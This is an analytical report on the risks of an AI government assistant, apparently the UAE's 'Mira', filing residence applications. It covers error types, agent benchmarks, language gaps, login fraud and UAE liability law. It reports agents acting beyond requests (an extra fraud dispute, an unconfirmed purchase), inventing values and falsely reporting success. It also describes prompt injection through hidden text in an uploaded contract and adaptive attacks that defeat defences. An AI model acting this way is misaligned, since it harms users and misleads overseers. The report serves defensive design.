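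The applicant's approval should apply only to the version on the screen. If Mira changes the salary or the fee after the applicant taps "Send", it should have to ask for approval again. The authority should store the approved version with the application it receives, so that anyone can later compare the two. The law on liability determines how far approval makes the applicant responsible for a mistake in the application.

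The address warning appears only because Mira fetched both records. If Mira had checked only the identity authority's file, the screen would show the old flat, and Sara would have to notice the mistake herself.

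## How applications go wrong

Suppose Sara skims the approval screen for her son's renewal, doesn't notice the old address and taps "Send this application". She won't learn of the mistake for several days. Other mistakes can happen earlier or later in the process, and the damage depends largely on when someone notices them.

### Misunderstood requests and wrong services

Sara might write, "Sort out my son's visa, he's leaving in June." She could want a renewal to cover the months until June or a cancellation, so a careful assistant would ask which. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents with simulated bank customers, and some models settled on an early guess instead of asking. CAR-bench, a test of AI assistants for cars, scores ambiguous requests separately. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in all three attempts on 80% of ordinary tasks but on only 46% of ambiguous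 ones.

If Mira first restated the request as "Renew your son's permit for two years", Sara would notice a misunderstanding within seconds. Otherwise, she could not catch it until she reached the approval screen.

Mira could also understand the request but pick the wrong service, because the rules may require something other than what the person asked for. In one of Shi and colleagues' tasks, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a bank card, but the bank's rules require the agent to cancel it. The same could happen with permits if someone asked to renew one that lapsed long ago but the rules required a new application. The approval screen would name the service, but people may not know it is the wrong one. According to Saseendran, bin Taliah said people would no longer need to know which government body provides a service or what it requires. Many would therefore find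 out only when the authority rejected the application, possibly after they had paid a fee.

Some agents choose the right service and then do more than the person asked. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, describes one in *τ-knowledge*, its update on the same banking test. The agent orders a replacement card and also files a fraud dispute. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a real purchase that OpenAI's agent Operator made without the user's confirmation. If Mira sent an extra application, it wouldn't appear on Sara's screen for the renewal, so she would first learn of it when she was charged a fee or received an unexpected message.

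### Wrong records and invented values

In Sara's case, Mira copies her old address and the number of her old tenancy contract. The application is complete and every field has the right format, so the authority's system accepts it. The authority then looks up the contract in the tenancy registry, finds that it ended months ago, and refuses the renewal. Sara learns this three days later from a message saying she has no valid tenancy contract, which is confusing because her current contract is valid.

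If the authority had checked the address only against its own file, the two would have matched and the authority would have granted the permit. Sara might then have found the mistake only when an official letter went to her old flat.

A mismatched record is one that belongs to someone else. Mismatches are most likely when software searches by name, for example in a private employer's payroll. Sara would probably notice a salary twice her own on the approval screen, but not one that differed from hers by 200 dirhams.

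An agent can also invent a value. If the salary record is unavailable, it may enter a plausible number instead of reporting that it has no figure. CAR-bench includes tasks in which the agent lacks information or a function it needs and should say so. Claude Opus 4.6 handled 48% of these tasks correctly in all three attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5 handled 60%.

Ordinary software can stop most invented values by accepting a value only if it comes with the record it was taken from. It can also look the value up, since an invented contract number usually won't match any contract. Sara's old address is harder to catch because it comes from a real contract.

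### Applications sent twice, or never

If the connection fails after Mira sends a renewal but before the authority replies, it is unclear whether the application arrived. Sending it again may result in two applications and two fees, but not sending it may leave the authority with none. The usual solution is to give each application a unique number before the first attempt. Mira can then safely send it again, because the authority's system will recognise the number and ignore any duplicate.

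Sara would notice a second fee on her bank statement, but a missing application is harder to notice because she would be waiting for a decision whether or not the authority had received the application.

The worst failure is a false report of success, because it gives Sara a reason to stop checking. An agent might mistake an error message for a confirmation, or complete only part of a request, as Sierra found voice agents sometimes do. If Sara asked Mira to update her address and renew her son's permit, it might update only the address and tell her that both were done. She could find out when an airport officer told her that the permit had expired. To prevent this, Mira's software, rather than the AI model, could control the "Sent" status and show it only after the authority returned a reference number.

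### How reliably agents follow rules

The closest published evidence on Mira's kind of work comes from τ-bench, a family of tests that Sierra introduced in 2024. One AI model plays a customer with a request, such as changing a flight. The AI agent being tested talks to the customer, follows a written policy and uses software tools to change records. The test then compares the final database with the correct one, so an agent that is polite but makes the wrong booking fails.

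The family's main measure of reliability is pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all k separate attempts at the same task. If an agent makes n attempts and c succeed, its score for the task is the number of ways to choose k of the successes divided by the number of ways to choose k of the attempts. An agent that succeeds three times out of four has a pass^1 of 75%. Its pass^2 is 50%, because both attempts succeed in three of the six possible pairs, and its pass^4 is zero. The final score is the average over all tasks.

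In 2024 the strongest agent tested, which used GPT-4o, succeeded in all eight attempts at fewer than a quarter of the shop tasks. Scores on the original kinds of task have since risen sharply. The newest figures here come from *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese version that also corrects faults in the original. The banking tasks are in English.

| Task | Agent | One attempt | All four attempts |
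|---|---|---|---|
| Phone support (Yano and colleagues) | Claude Fable 5 | 99.4% | Not reported |
| Airline bookings (Yano and colleagues) | Claude Fable 5 | 90.7% | Not reported |
| Shop orders (Yano and colleagues) | Claude Fable 5 | 84.5% | Not reported |
| Banking, March 2026 (Sierra) | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% |
| Banking, later in 2026 (Sierra) | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% |

Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* has a higher banking score, 51.3% for the model Qwen3.8 Max, but no figure for repeated attempts.

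Banking is much harder because of its rules. The agent has to work from 698 documents, and an average task requires about 19 of them and more than nine actions. Even when Shi and colleagues gave agents exactly the documents they needed, the best agent completed only about 40% of the tasks.

If GPT-5.5 had the same 37.4% chance of success on every task, it would succeed four times in a row on only about 2% of them. It did so on 20.6%, so it must get some tasks right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. If Mira's errors cluster like this, an average across all services would be a poor guide to any one of them. Passport renewals could work almost every time while one type of family permit failed repeatedly.

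The tests themselves have had errors. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including wrong answer keys. Yano and colleagues found that the scoring left out attempts in which an agent kept returning nothing. As a result, one small model scored 93.3% on the English airline tasks instead of the 28.7% it would have scored with those attempts counted.

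Princeton's corrected list, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, keeps 26 tasks, and its top-ranked agent completes 83.1% of them. The list also measures whether agents can tell when they have failed. When one of the top agent's successes was paired with one of its failures, the agent had reported more confidence in the success 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Mira would therefore need a better signal than its own confidence to decide when to pass a case to an employee.

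Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. They counted an agent as more reliable if it gave the same result on repeated runs, handled reworded requests and software faults, and could predict its own failures.

These tests don't measure Mira's error rate. Their designers made many of the tasks difficult on purpose, while a permit renewal follows much the same steps each time, and ordinary software can enforce most of those steps. But residence rules may be more like the banking documents than like a flight change, so the banking scores are a reason to launch the rule-heavy services last.

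### Arabic, Hindi, Tagalog and Urdu

People will be able to use their own language with Mira, Saseendran reported, but most tests of agents are in English.

The most relevant Arabic study is *Arabic Prompts with English Tools* (Kubrak, El-Moselhy and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Saudi Arabia's social insurance agency. It measured whether models picked the right software function and filled in every value correctly, a task close to filling in a form. Accuracy fell by 5–10% on average when users wrote in Arabic, even when the function descriptions were also in Arabic. The study tested five fairly small open models, so the gap may be narrower for whatever model Mira uses.

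*TelcoAgent-Bench* (2026) tests agents for telecoms engineers in English and Arabic, including how well they recognise a request with and without a list of possible answers. Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) report in *OmnilingualGAIA2* that the benchmark's gap between the two languages widens when agents have fewer constraints. To limit this gap, Mira could match each request to a fixed list of services.

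Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues (2026) found in *τ-Multilingual* that voice agents completed nearly as many tasks in Hindi as in English (within 3.2 percentage points), but they weren't very good in English either. Averaged over six languages, the five voice systems completed between 36% and 75% of calls. Text agents did better than voice agents by at least 16.8 points in every language, although they also used different models. People who speak to Mira may therefore get worse results than people who type.

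In *SEATauBench*, Nguyen, Adila and colleagues (2026) found that three models completed 51% of tasks when the conversation, rules and records were all in Filipino, a standard form of Tagalog, compared with 62% in English. Changing only the language of the conversation made little difference on average across the five languages they tested. This is a reason to let people write to Mira in Tagalog while it works with records in the language the agencies already use.

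None of these four studies reports a result for Urdu, which many Pakistani residents speak. Ray and colleagues included a simulated caller who spoke Hindi with Urdu influences, but that is weak evidence about written Urdu, which uses a different script from Hindi.

Caciolai and colleagues tested seven agents in English and ten other languages. All seven did worse in the other languages, by 8.8 to 18.4 points. The researchers attributed 55% of the gap to the agents and 35% to bad translation of the test, so the gap overstates the agents' weakness.

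An assistant can fail to find a person's record when it searches by name. In Ray and colleagues' test, looking up a customer by exact name worked in 81–85% of English calls but only 26–56% of Korean ones, often because agents swapped the family name and given name. Yano and colleagues saw lookups fail when the customer's name was in Japanese script and the database had it in English letters. An Arabic name can also have several Latin spellings, such as Mohammed and Muhammad. Mira can avoid this problem in UAE registers by searching with the Emirates ID number, but not when it has to match a foreign birth certificate that has no such number.

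### What small error rates add up to

Suppose an application takes twelve steps, such as identifying the service, finding each record and filling in each field. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and errors are independent, all twelve succeed about 89% of the time (0.99¹²). If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, that rises to about 99%. These figures are illustrative, not estimates of Mira's performance.

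That still leaves about 1% of applications wrong. If Mira sent 10 million applications a year, 100,000 of them would contain a mistake. Checks would reduce this number, as in this example with invented rates:

| Stage | Wrong applications caught | Wrong applications left |
|---|---|---|
| Mira prepares 10 million applications, 1% of them wrong | 0 | 100,000 |
| Automatic rules catch 60% | 60,000 | 40,000 |
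| Applicants catch a quarter of the rest | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| The deciding authority catches two thirds of the rest | 20,000 | 10,000 |

An automatic rule might reject a salary with a missing digit or a tenancy contract that has ended. A mistake caught at this stage does the least harm, because Mira can correct it before anyone sees it. Sara is among the 20,000 in the last row. The authority caught the error, but it refused her application, and her son's permit is now closer to expiring. The other 10,000 people have permits or licences based on wrong facts, and most of them don't know it.

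A check helps only if it uses different information from the step it is checking. A rule that compared Sara's address with the identity authority's file would approve her old address every time, because the address came from that file. Checks also stop some correct applications. If the automatic rules flagged 0.5% of the 9.9 million correct ones, 49,500 people would face an unnecessary query.

### The 90% accuracy target

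Gulf News gave no baseline for the Cabinet's target of improving the "quality and accuracy of government outputs" by 90%, so the target could mean at least three things.

It could mean 90% fewer errors, which is the most sensible reading, though it would require very different error rates from different agencies. If 5% of applications contain a mistake today, the target would be 0.5%, or 50,000 out of 10 million. It could also mean that the accuracy rate rises by 90%, but a service that is 95% accurate today would then have to be more than 180% accurate. Or it could mean reaching 90% accuracy, which would allow a million wrong applications out of 10 million and might be worse than the present system.

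The government would need to measure errors in today's online forms and service centres before Mira replaces them for the target to be meaningful. Auditors could take a random sample of each service's 2026 applications, check every fact against the best available evidence, and count the applications with at least one error that could affect the decision. They would also need to count wrong decisions, since an accurate application can still be decided wrongly.

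Auditors would need a fairly large sample to measure how much Mira reduces errors. If they checked 2,000 applications and found 20 wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate would be roughly 0.6% to 1.5%. If Mira then cut errors by 90%, a second sample of 2,000 would contain about two, too few to measure the improvement well. A sample of 20,000 would contain about 20. Auditors should check Mira's applications by hand too, because counting only complaints and refusals would miss errors that the authority accepted.

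"Quality" needs its own measure. If it covers speed or satisfaction, a faster service with more errors could still meet a combined target.

### Stolen logins

Some wrong applications will be deliberate. Arabian Business reported that Dubai Police issued a banking warning after arresting members of a UAE Pass fraud gang. Digital identity scammers usually deceive the person rather than break the encryption. A criminal poses as a bank employee or official and persuades someone to read out a one-time code or confirm a login that the criminal started.

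UAE Pass added a matching code to website logins in 2024. The code helps protect people who tap "confirm" by habit, but a convincing caller can tell the victim which code to choose. There appear to be no public figures on how much the code has reduced fraud. UAE banks began phasing out one-time codes sent by text and email in 2025.

Mira would make a stolen login more useful to a criminal. In one conversation, the criminal could ask for the victim's salary, address and family details, then have Mira change a phone number so that warnings no longer reach the victim. The victim might notice only when those messages stopped.

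A face check before any costly application or change of contact details would stop a criminal who had only the login. A notice to both the old and new phone numbers, and a one-day wait before the change takes effect, would give the victim time to object. But the face check would not help if a caller had persuaded the victim to complete it.

### Hidden instructions in documents

A person can also attack Mira through prompt injection, which means putting instructions for an AI model in a file or other text that the model is meant to read only as information. For example, a tenancy contract could contain an instruction in tiny white letters to ignore the task and do something else. Mira would read this instruction, but Sara would see an ordinary contract from her landlord. Sara might notice a changed field on the approval screen, but she probably wouldn't notice that Mira had copied one of her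 other records into a message.

Training and filters reduce the risk, but their measured effect depends heavily on the attacker. When Anthropic tested a browser agent in August 2025, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without its new defences and 11.2% with them. That November it reported a rate of about 1% for a newer model under a different test. In October 2025 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues examined 12 published defences, most of which had let through almost no attacks in their original evaluations. They adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

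A stronger approach is to limit what an agent can do after it has read an untrusted file. Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) proposed CaMeL, in which one model plans the task from the user's request alone. A second model reads the documents but can't use any tools, and ordinary software tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks forbidden uses. In their tests, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with guaranteed protection against the attacks it covers, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence.

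For Sara's renewal, the second model could be limited to returning a contract number, an address and an end date. A hidden instruction to open her medical file would then have no effect. This limit would not stop a forged end date, which looks like any other date, so Mira would have to check the date against the tenancy registry. Taking the contract details directly from the registry would be safer still, because Sara would not need to upload a file.

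## Who answers for a wrong application, and how it is put right

The identity authority has refused Sara's renewal application because it included a tenancy contract that ended months ago. Her son still needs a permit, and someone has to pay for the wasted fee and any fine. Whether Sara should pay depends partly on attribution, the legal rule for deciding who is treated as having taken an automated action.

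### Whose application it was

The relevant law, the UAE Government's *Federal Decree-Law No. (46) of 2021 On Electronic Transactions and Trust Services* (2021), has been in force since January 2022. Mira fits its definition of an automated electronic agent, which is an information system that operates wholly or partly by itself, without a person intervening at the time.

Article 11 makes a contract valid even if software concluded it with no person directly involved. Sara's renewal isn't a contract, so Article 12 matters more to her. It applies to electronic documents in general and sets out when the recipient may treat one as coming from a particular person.

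If Sara tapped "Send this application", she probably sent it herself, and it counts as hers. If Mira sent it under a standing permission, it could still legally count as Sara's in two ways. The first is if a person with authority to act for her sent it. Mira isn't a legal person, but the government body that runs it presumably is. The second is if it was sent by an automated agent programmed "by or on behalf of" her. Sara never programmed Mira, so a court would have to decide whether giving it instructions is enough.

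The authority may then assume that this is the document she meant to send, unless it knows or should know that a technical malfunction during transmission caused an error. Sara's old address was in the application before Mira transmitted it, so this exception doesn't help her.

Attribution lets the authority process the application as Sara's, but it doesn't make the address correct or determine who is responsible for the mistake. Similarly, if a secretary types the wrong date in a company's letter, the letter is still the company's, but the company can hold the secretary responsible.

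### What a login or signature commits her to

Decree-Law 46 places duties on people who use a digital identity or sign electronically. Sara must take care that nobody else uses her UAE Pass account or signing key, and must report it if she learns that either may be compromised. She must also keep data accurate, but only if it relates to the digital identity or the signing certificate, so she would not breach this duty by signing an application with an old address in it.

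The authority has duties too, because it relies on her identity and signature. It must check that they are valid and choose a level of security that suits the value and importance of the transaction. If it accepts a signature it should not have relied on, it bears the risk and must answer for any damage to the signer. An authority that cancelled a residence permit after only a login would find that decision hard to defend.

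The law also gives Sara an argument against letting Mira sign for her. An advanced signature must be under the signatory's control, and a device used for the highest grade of signature must not alter the data or withhold it from the signatory before signing. If Mira could trigger Sara's signature on a document she hadn't seen, she could argue that the signing met neither condition.

These rules are harsher on victims of fraud. If the authority properly follows a verification procedure that Sara has approved, it may treat the resulting document as hers. She has arguably approved UAE Pass's procedure by registering with it, so a document sent by a criminal who passed the checks could bind her, at least at first. The authority can't rely on the document if it should have known that it was false, or once Sara has told the authority that she didn't send it and the authority has had time to act.

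### Rules written for contracts

UNCITRAL (2025), the UN commission that drafts model trade laws, takes a slightly different approach in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024. The parties to a contract can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't, the law attributes each action to the person who "uses the system for that purpose", even if the outcome was unexpected.

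It is hard to say who counts as Mira's user, because Sara uses it to apply for a permit and the government uses it to deliver a service. With a company's purchasing software, usually only one party could be called the user.

The model law also bars the other side from relying on an automated action if the first party could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the first party didn't expect it. By analogy, this rule would help Sara if the authority found both contracts when it searched the tenancy registry. Few people would knowingly apply with a contract that has ended when they have a valid one, so the authority should suspect a mistake and ask her.

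Article 14 of the UN's 2005 Electronic Communications Convention lets a person withdraw the part of a message that contains an input error, such as typing 100 instead of 10, if they were dealing with another party's automated system and it gave them no chance to correct the error. They must report the error as soon as possible after learning of it, and must not have benefited from anything they received.

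This would be a good rule for Mira, but as it stands it wouldn't cover Sara, because Mira, not Sara, entered the old address. The convention applies to business contracts between parties in different countries and excludes contracts for personal or family purposes. The UAE does not appear to have joined it.

In 2025, the European Law Institute adopted model rules for assistants that act for consumers, according to *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026). These rules, too, are for contracts.

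Decree-Law 46 goes further by letting government bodies accept documents and issue permits electronically with full legal effect, so its attribution rule should cover Sara's renewal unless the Cabinet excludes that kind of transaction. But the rule was designed for trade, where a business can negotiate over who bears errors or find another supplier. It fits an application to the state poorly, because Sara can't negotiate with the identity authority and no one else can issue the permit.

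### Five candidates and four cases

Besides Sara, the body that runs Mira could be responsible, since Mira chose the address. So could the agency that held the wrong record, the authority that decided the application, and the company that supplied the AI model. In Sara's case the identity authority both held the old address and refused the renewal.

The table applies the rules above and the new civil code's compensation rules to four versions of her case. The results are inferences, because no UAE court appears to have ruled on an AI agent that applied for a permit.

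| Case | Sara | Body running Mira | Agency with the wrong record | Deciding authority | Model supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She approved a screen showing the old address | Some share, because she could have caught it | A large share if it could have found the newer record | Some share if she had reported her move | Little, unless it saw the valid contract and didn't ask | Answers mainly to the government, under its contract |
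| The screen hid the address | Little or none | Most of it | Same as above | Same as above | Same as above |
| Mira used a standing permission | Some share if she had agreed to report changes and didn't | Most of it if Mira never checked that her details still applied | Same as above | Same as above | Same as above |
| A fraudster used her account | Some share if she was careless or slow to report it | Some share if it skipped a sensible check | None, unless its error helped the fraudster | Some share if it relied on too weak an identity check | Little, unless a fault in the model let the fraudster in |

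In a fraud case, the provider of the signature service may also be liable, because Decree-Law 46 makes such providers liable for damage they cause by breaching their duties. Sara could claim against the provider if a fault in its signing service gave the criminal access.

The supplier is the hardest party for Sara to pursue. She has no contract with it, may not know its name, and would need to show that the error was caused by the model rather than by the instructions or records the government provided. The government is much better placed to recover the money from the supplier afterwards.

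Chesterman (2026), in *They can book trips and manage work projects*, argues that the law can deal with many of AI agents' mistakes, and that harder questions arise when delegation becomes loss of control. The use of Sara's old address is a mistake the law can deal with, because Mira did what Sara asked using a real record, and every other party is a person or organisation that a court can identify.

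### Compensation from the state

Anyone researching a claim needs to check which civil code a guide refers to, because a new code came into force on 1 June 2026 and replaced the 1985 code entirely, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New UAE Civil Transactions Law Updates Requirements for Corporate Practice*. Harding (2026) warns in *A Practical Review for Construction Lawyers* that English translations don't show every change, although most changes do not appear legally significant.

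The *Federal Decree by Law of 2025 Promulgating the Civil Transactions Law* (2025) requires whoever causes harm to compensate for it. The rule covers individuals and legal persons, which should include federal authorities, but special laws can set different rules. Mira itself can't owe Sara anything because it is neither an individual nor a legal person.

Under the code, someone who causes harm directly must pay without any further condition. For indirect harm, a claimant generally has to show wrongdoing or intent, though the English translation is unclear on this point. If a direct and an indirect cause combine, the direct actor is responsible. The body running Mira could therefore argue that the identity authority harmed Sara directly by refusing her application. The authority could reply that it was right to refuse an application with an expired contract. Sara might have to claim against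 both.

She could also argue that employees of the body running Mira set it up carelessly, for example by letting it use an address without checking its date. An employer is liable for harm its staff cause in their work. The employees have some protection if they reasonably followed their superiors' orders and took due care.

Article 271 might offer an easier route, because Sara would not have to find the employee who made the mistake. It makes whoever controls machinery, or things that need special care, liable for the harm those things cause, unless the harm was unavoidable. But a court might not treat software that fills in forms as a thing that needs special care.

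Compensation covers actual losses and lost profits if they follow naturally from the harmful act. Sara could claim the second application fee and the fine, and perhaps a day's lost pay. The court can reduce or refuse compensation if she contributed to the harm. It can also order the responsible party to put things back as they were before the harm. Having the fine cancelled or her record corrected may matter more to her than money.

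If Mira sent the renewal twice and she paid two fees, she would have a simpler claim because she wouldn't need to prove that anyone was at fault. Someone who receives a payment that wasn't due must return it, unless the payer knew it wasn't due.

Renewing a permit unasked would fit the aim that The National's *The Mira app is an investment in time itself* (2026) describes. If Mira did this, an old rule in the code called *fadalah* might apply. It covers someone who looks after another person's affairs without being asked or legally obliged to. The helper must take ordinary care, tell the person as soon as they can and account for what they did. The rule would not apply if a law required the government to renew permits automatically, but its duties would still be a sensible minimum for Mira.

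### Whether a false statement could be Sara's offence

An application can count as Sara's without making her a criminal. Attribution makes the document hers, but nothing in Decree-Law 46 also attributes Mira's knowledge to her. Even if Mira had read the new tenancy contract, that would not mean Sara knew her application contained the old one.

Decree-Law 46 punishes people who forge electronic documents, with heavier penalties for forging government documents. It punishes people who use a counterfeit document only if they do so "knowingly". Sara's old contract is genuine but expired, so using it by mistake seems unlikely to be forgery.

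Under the general penal code, Federal Decree-Law 31 of 2021, carelessness can be enough for an offence unless the law requires intent. Forgery requires intent, because the person must mean to pass the document off as genuine. But a law on a particular benefit or permit could set a lower standard for false statements, so Sara's lack of knowledge should be a strong defence but may not be a complete one for every offence.

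If the authority had granted the permit based on the wrong address and she relied on that address again after noticing the mistake, she could no longer say that she didn't know about it. Reporting the error promptly protects her and corrects the record.

The penal code also makes companies liable for offences that their representatives or agents commit on their behalf, but it exempts government bodies. A company that used Mira to send false payroll figures could therefore face prosecution, while the government body that runs Mira could not. Individual officials could still be prosecuted for their own offences.

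### Putting the application right

Sara's son has seven days left on his permit when the refusal arrives. She could proceed as follows:

1. **Save the evidence.** She takes screenshots of the conversation, the approval screen, the receipt and the refusal. Mira may not let her reopen the screen later.
2. **Correct the record.** She asks the identity authority to replace her old address. The right to correction in the privacy law doesn't bind government bodies, so she depends on the authority's own procedure.
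3. **Resubmit.** She sends a new application with the current contract, by hand if Mira keeps choosing the old one. If the authority will accept the contract as proof, she shouldn't wait for it to finish correcting its file.
4. **Challenge the fine.** If the permit has lapsed, she asks the authority to cancel the fine because a government system caused the delay.
5. **Complain.** She complains to the authority and to the body running Mira, and asks each for its records. A complaint about UAE Pass would go to TDRA under Decree-Law 46, or to the new AI and data authority once it has taken over that work.
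6. **Appeal to the authority.** She asks it to reconsider the refusal and attaches the valid contract.
7. **Go to court.** She can ask a court to annul the refusal, claim compensation, or both.

The standard fine for overstaying has been 50 dirhams a day since the government unified its rates in 2022. If the authority took 19 days to put everything right, the permit would be 12 days late, and the fine for all 12 days would be 600 dirhams. Many permits have a grace period after they expire, up to six months for some types, so Sara might owe nothing. She should check which period applies to her son.

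Complaining does not necessarily stop the fine. The most useful reform would be to pause the fine automatically from the day a person reports an error that a government system may have caused. The authority could restart it if the person was wrong.

The exact time an application arrived can matter. Under Decree-Law 46, an electronic document arrives when it enters the system the recipient has designated for it. An application that entered the authority's system at 11:58 p.m. on the last day would therefore be on time even if nobody opened it until morning. A receipt creates a presumption that the document arrived, but doesn't show that the recipient accepted its contents.

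Under the general federal rule, a person has only 60 days after learning of an administrative decision, such as this refusal, to ask a court to annul it. Appealing to the agency within that time interrupts the period. The agency then has 60 days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. After a refusal, the person has another 60 days to go to court. Emirate courts and particular services may have their own limits, so Sara should ask for the deadline in writing.

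A compensation claim has a longer time limit. She has three years from the day she learns of the damage and who is responsible, and no more than 15 years from the harmful act. So she could be too late to overturn the refusal but still have years to claim the 600 dirhams.

Few people would hire a lawyer over that amount, so most cases like Sara's will go no further than a complaint or an internal appeal. That makes it important who reads them. If the authority used another AI agent to answer complaints, the agent could check the same wrong file and confirm the refusal. Al Hassan (2026) argues in *When AI lightens the workload, decisions get heavier* that institutions must keep human judgement and accountability to preserve trust. Here that would mean an employee who can look at Sara's contract and change the decision.

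### What the audit log must hold

Sara can prove that her current contract is valid, but she would need the audit log to prove that Mira had access to it or that the screen didn't show the old address.

| What the log should contain | What it could prove |
|---|---|
| Sara's exact request and Mira's replies | What she asked for, and whether Mira misled her |
| The login and the permission Mira used | That she was present, or that Mira acted alone |
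| Each record Mira read, with the value and its last update | Where the old address came from |
| Records Mira found but didn't use, and the rule it applied | Whether it overlooked the new contract |
| The screen exactly as she saw it, including the language | Whether she had a real chance to spot the address |
| What she tapped, and when | Whether she approved this version |
| The application as the authority received it | Whether anything changed after approval |
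| The authority's receipt, its checks and the reasons for its decision | When the application arrived, and why the authority refused it |
| The versions of the AI model, its instructions and the software | Whether other people had the same fault |

The log entry for records Mira did not use is the easiest to forget. An ordinary log shows that Mira read the identity authority's file, which looks reasonable. A reviewer can spot the mistake only if the log also shows whether Mira checked the tenancy registry. The log should also record the rule the software applied, because an AI model's explanation of its own choice may be inaccurate.

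The government would control nearly all of this evidence. The body running Mira would hold the records of the conversation and the screen, each agency would hold its own entries, and UAE Pass would hold the evidence of the login. Decree-Law 46 requires government bodies to archive documents that carry an advanced or higher-grade signature, which would cover a signed application but not the screen Sara saw before signing.

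Sara might then need evidence from the bodies she was claiming against. Mira could largely solve this by giving her a sealed and timestamped copy of the main log entries when it submits the application, using a government electronic seal. Under Decree-Law 46, a seal of the highest grade is evidence that the information is authentic and unaltered, so she could show the copy to a court even if the agency's own log had disappeared.

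The government should also keep logs for longer than three years. Suppose Mira uses the old address in 2027, the authority grants the permit, and Sara discovers the error only in 2029, when an important letter goes to the wrong flat. She could have until 2032 to claim, but a log kept for only three years would be deleted in 2030. Keeping full conversations for that long would create a privacy risk, so the long-term copy should leave out anything that didn't affect the application.

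### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a relative's death. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The reply linked to another page of the website with the airline's policy, which didn't allow refunds for completed trips. Moffatt bought tickets and applied for the reduction afterwards, but Air Canada refused it.

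In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal found that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also saw no reason why Moffatt, the customer, should have checked one part of the website against another.

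The reasoning fits Mira well, because the state would find it just as hard to explain why people should trust its address file but not the assistant that reads it. A screenshot of the chatbot's answer also helped Moffatt's case.

But the decision doesn't bind UAE courts, or even other courts in Canada. It concerned a private company that gave wrong advice to a paying customer. The chatbot did not file anything for Moffatt, and Air Canada had no approval screen to point to. The case is good authority that an organisation can't blame its own software, but it is little help in deciding how to divide a loss when the user approved the mistake.

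### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when a state relies on its own records and leaves people to prove them wrong. From 2015, the government compared the income that benefit recipients reported every two weeks with the annual income in their tax records. When the two didn't match, the system often spread the annual figure evenly across the year.

This could produce a false debt from correct records. A student who earned 13,000 Australian dollars in six months of work and then claimed benefits for the other six would appear to have earned 500 dollars every fortnight, including while on benefits. The government would then ask the student to explain the difference. People who couldn't find old payslips, or never saw the letter, could be billed for money they didn't owe.

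In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt based on this averaging was unlawful. A judge who later approved a settlement found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.7 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people and collected about 751 million of it. A royal commission reported in 2023 that officials had continued the scheme despite warnings about its legality.

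Robodebt did not use an AI agent, and its basic calculation was simple enough to do by hand. It also demanded money from people, while Mira is meant to help them get something. A more capable AI model would not have fixed Robodebt, because the government had no legal basis for treating averaged income as proof of a debt.

The resemblance is in who has to do the work after an error. If the authority could refuse Sara because of its own old record and then require her to find out where the address came from, she would be doing its auditors' job. She can manage that with one tenancy contract, but someone who doesn't understand the refusal or has already left the country may not be able to. It would be fairer to require Sara to show her correct address and the government to explain how the wrong one got into her application.

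### Should the person who approves bear the error?

There is a reasonable case for making Sara responsible for whatever she approves. She knows where she lives, even if a register has the wrong address, and she was the last person who could have stopped the application. Taxpayers are already responsible for returns that an accountant prepares. If people could blame Mira for anything they had approved, some would stop checking, and a few would deliberately approve mistakes that benefited them.

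The case holds only if she had a real chance to check. If the screen hid the address, displayed it in a language she couldn't read, or buried it among 40 other entries, her approval proves little about the address. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system over which they had little control. An approval button could put Sara in that position while the people who designed the screen faced no consequences.

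The more persuasive rule would make Sara's approval count only for facts that the screen showed clearly and let her change. Her approval would count for less if the government's own records contradicted a fact and Mira didn't tell her. The civil code's rule on shared fault already allows a court to divide a loss this way. If Sara skimmed past a plainly visible address, she might bear part of the loss, but the body running Mira would still have to explain why it proposed an address that another government record contradicted.

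The government could also adapt the input-error rule to let people withdraw or correct an application without a second fee if Mira gave them no real chance to correct a fact and they reported the mistake promptly. This would cost little if the authority had not yet decided the case, and it would give agencies a reason to build better screens.

No terms of use for Mira appear to have been published by early December 2026, so it is unknown whether people will have to accept responsibility for everything it submits. The UAE Government's *Terms and conditions* for its existing portal give some reason for concern. Under them, TDRA is not responsible "under any circumstances" for loss from using the portal, and users are solely liable for their behaviour on it. The terms also disclaim responsibility for damage connected with a breach by a user or anyone acting on the user's behalf.

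Those terms were written for a website that mainly provides information. If Mira used the same terms, they might not be enforceable, because Article 257 of the new civil code voids any condition that removes or reduces liability for a harmful act. A special law could still limit the government's liability for Mira.
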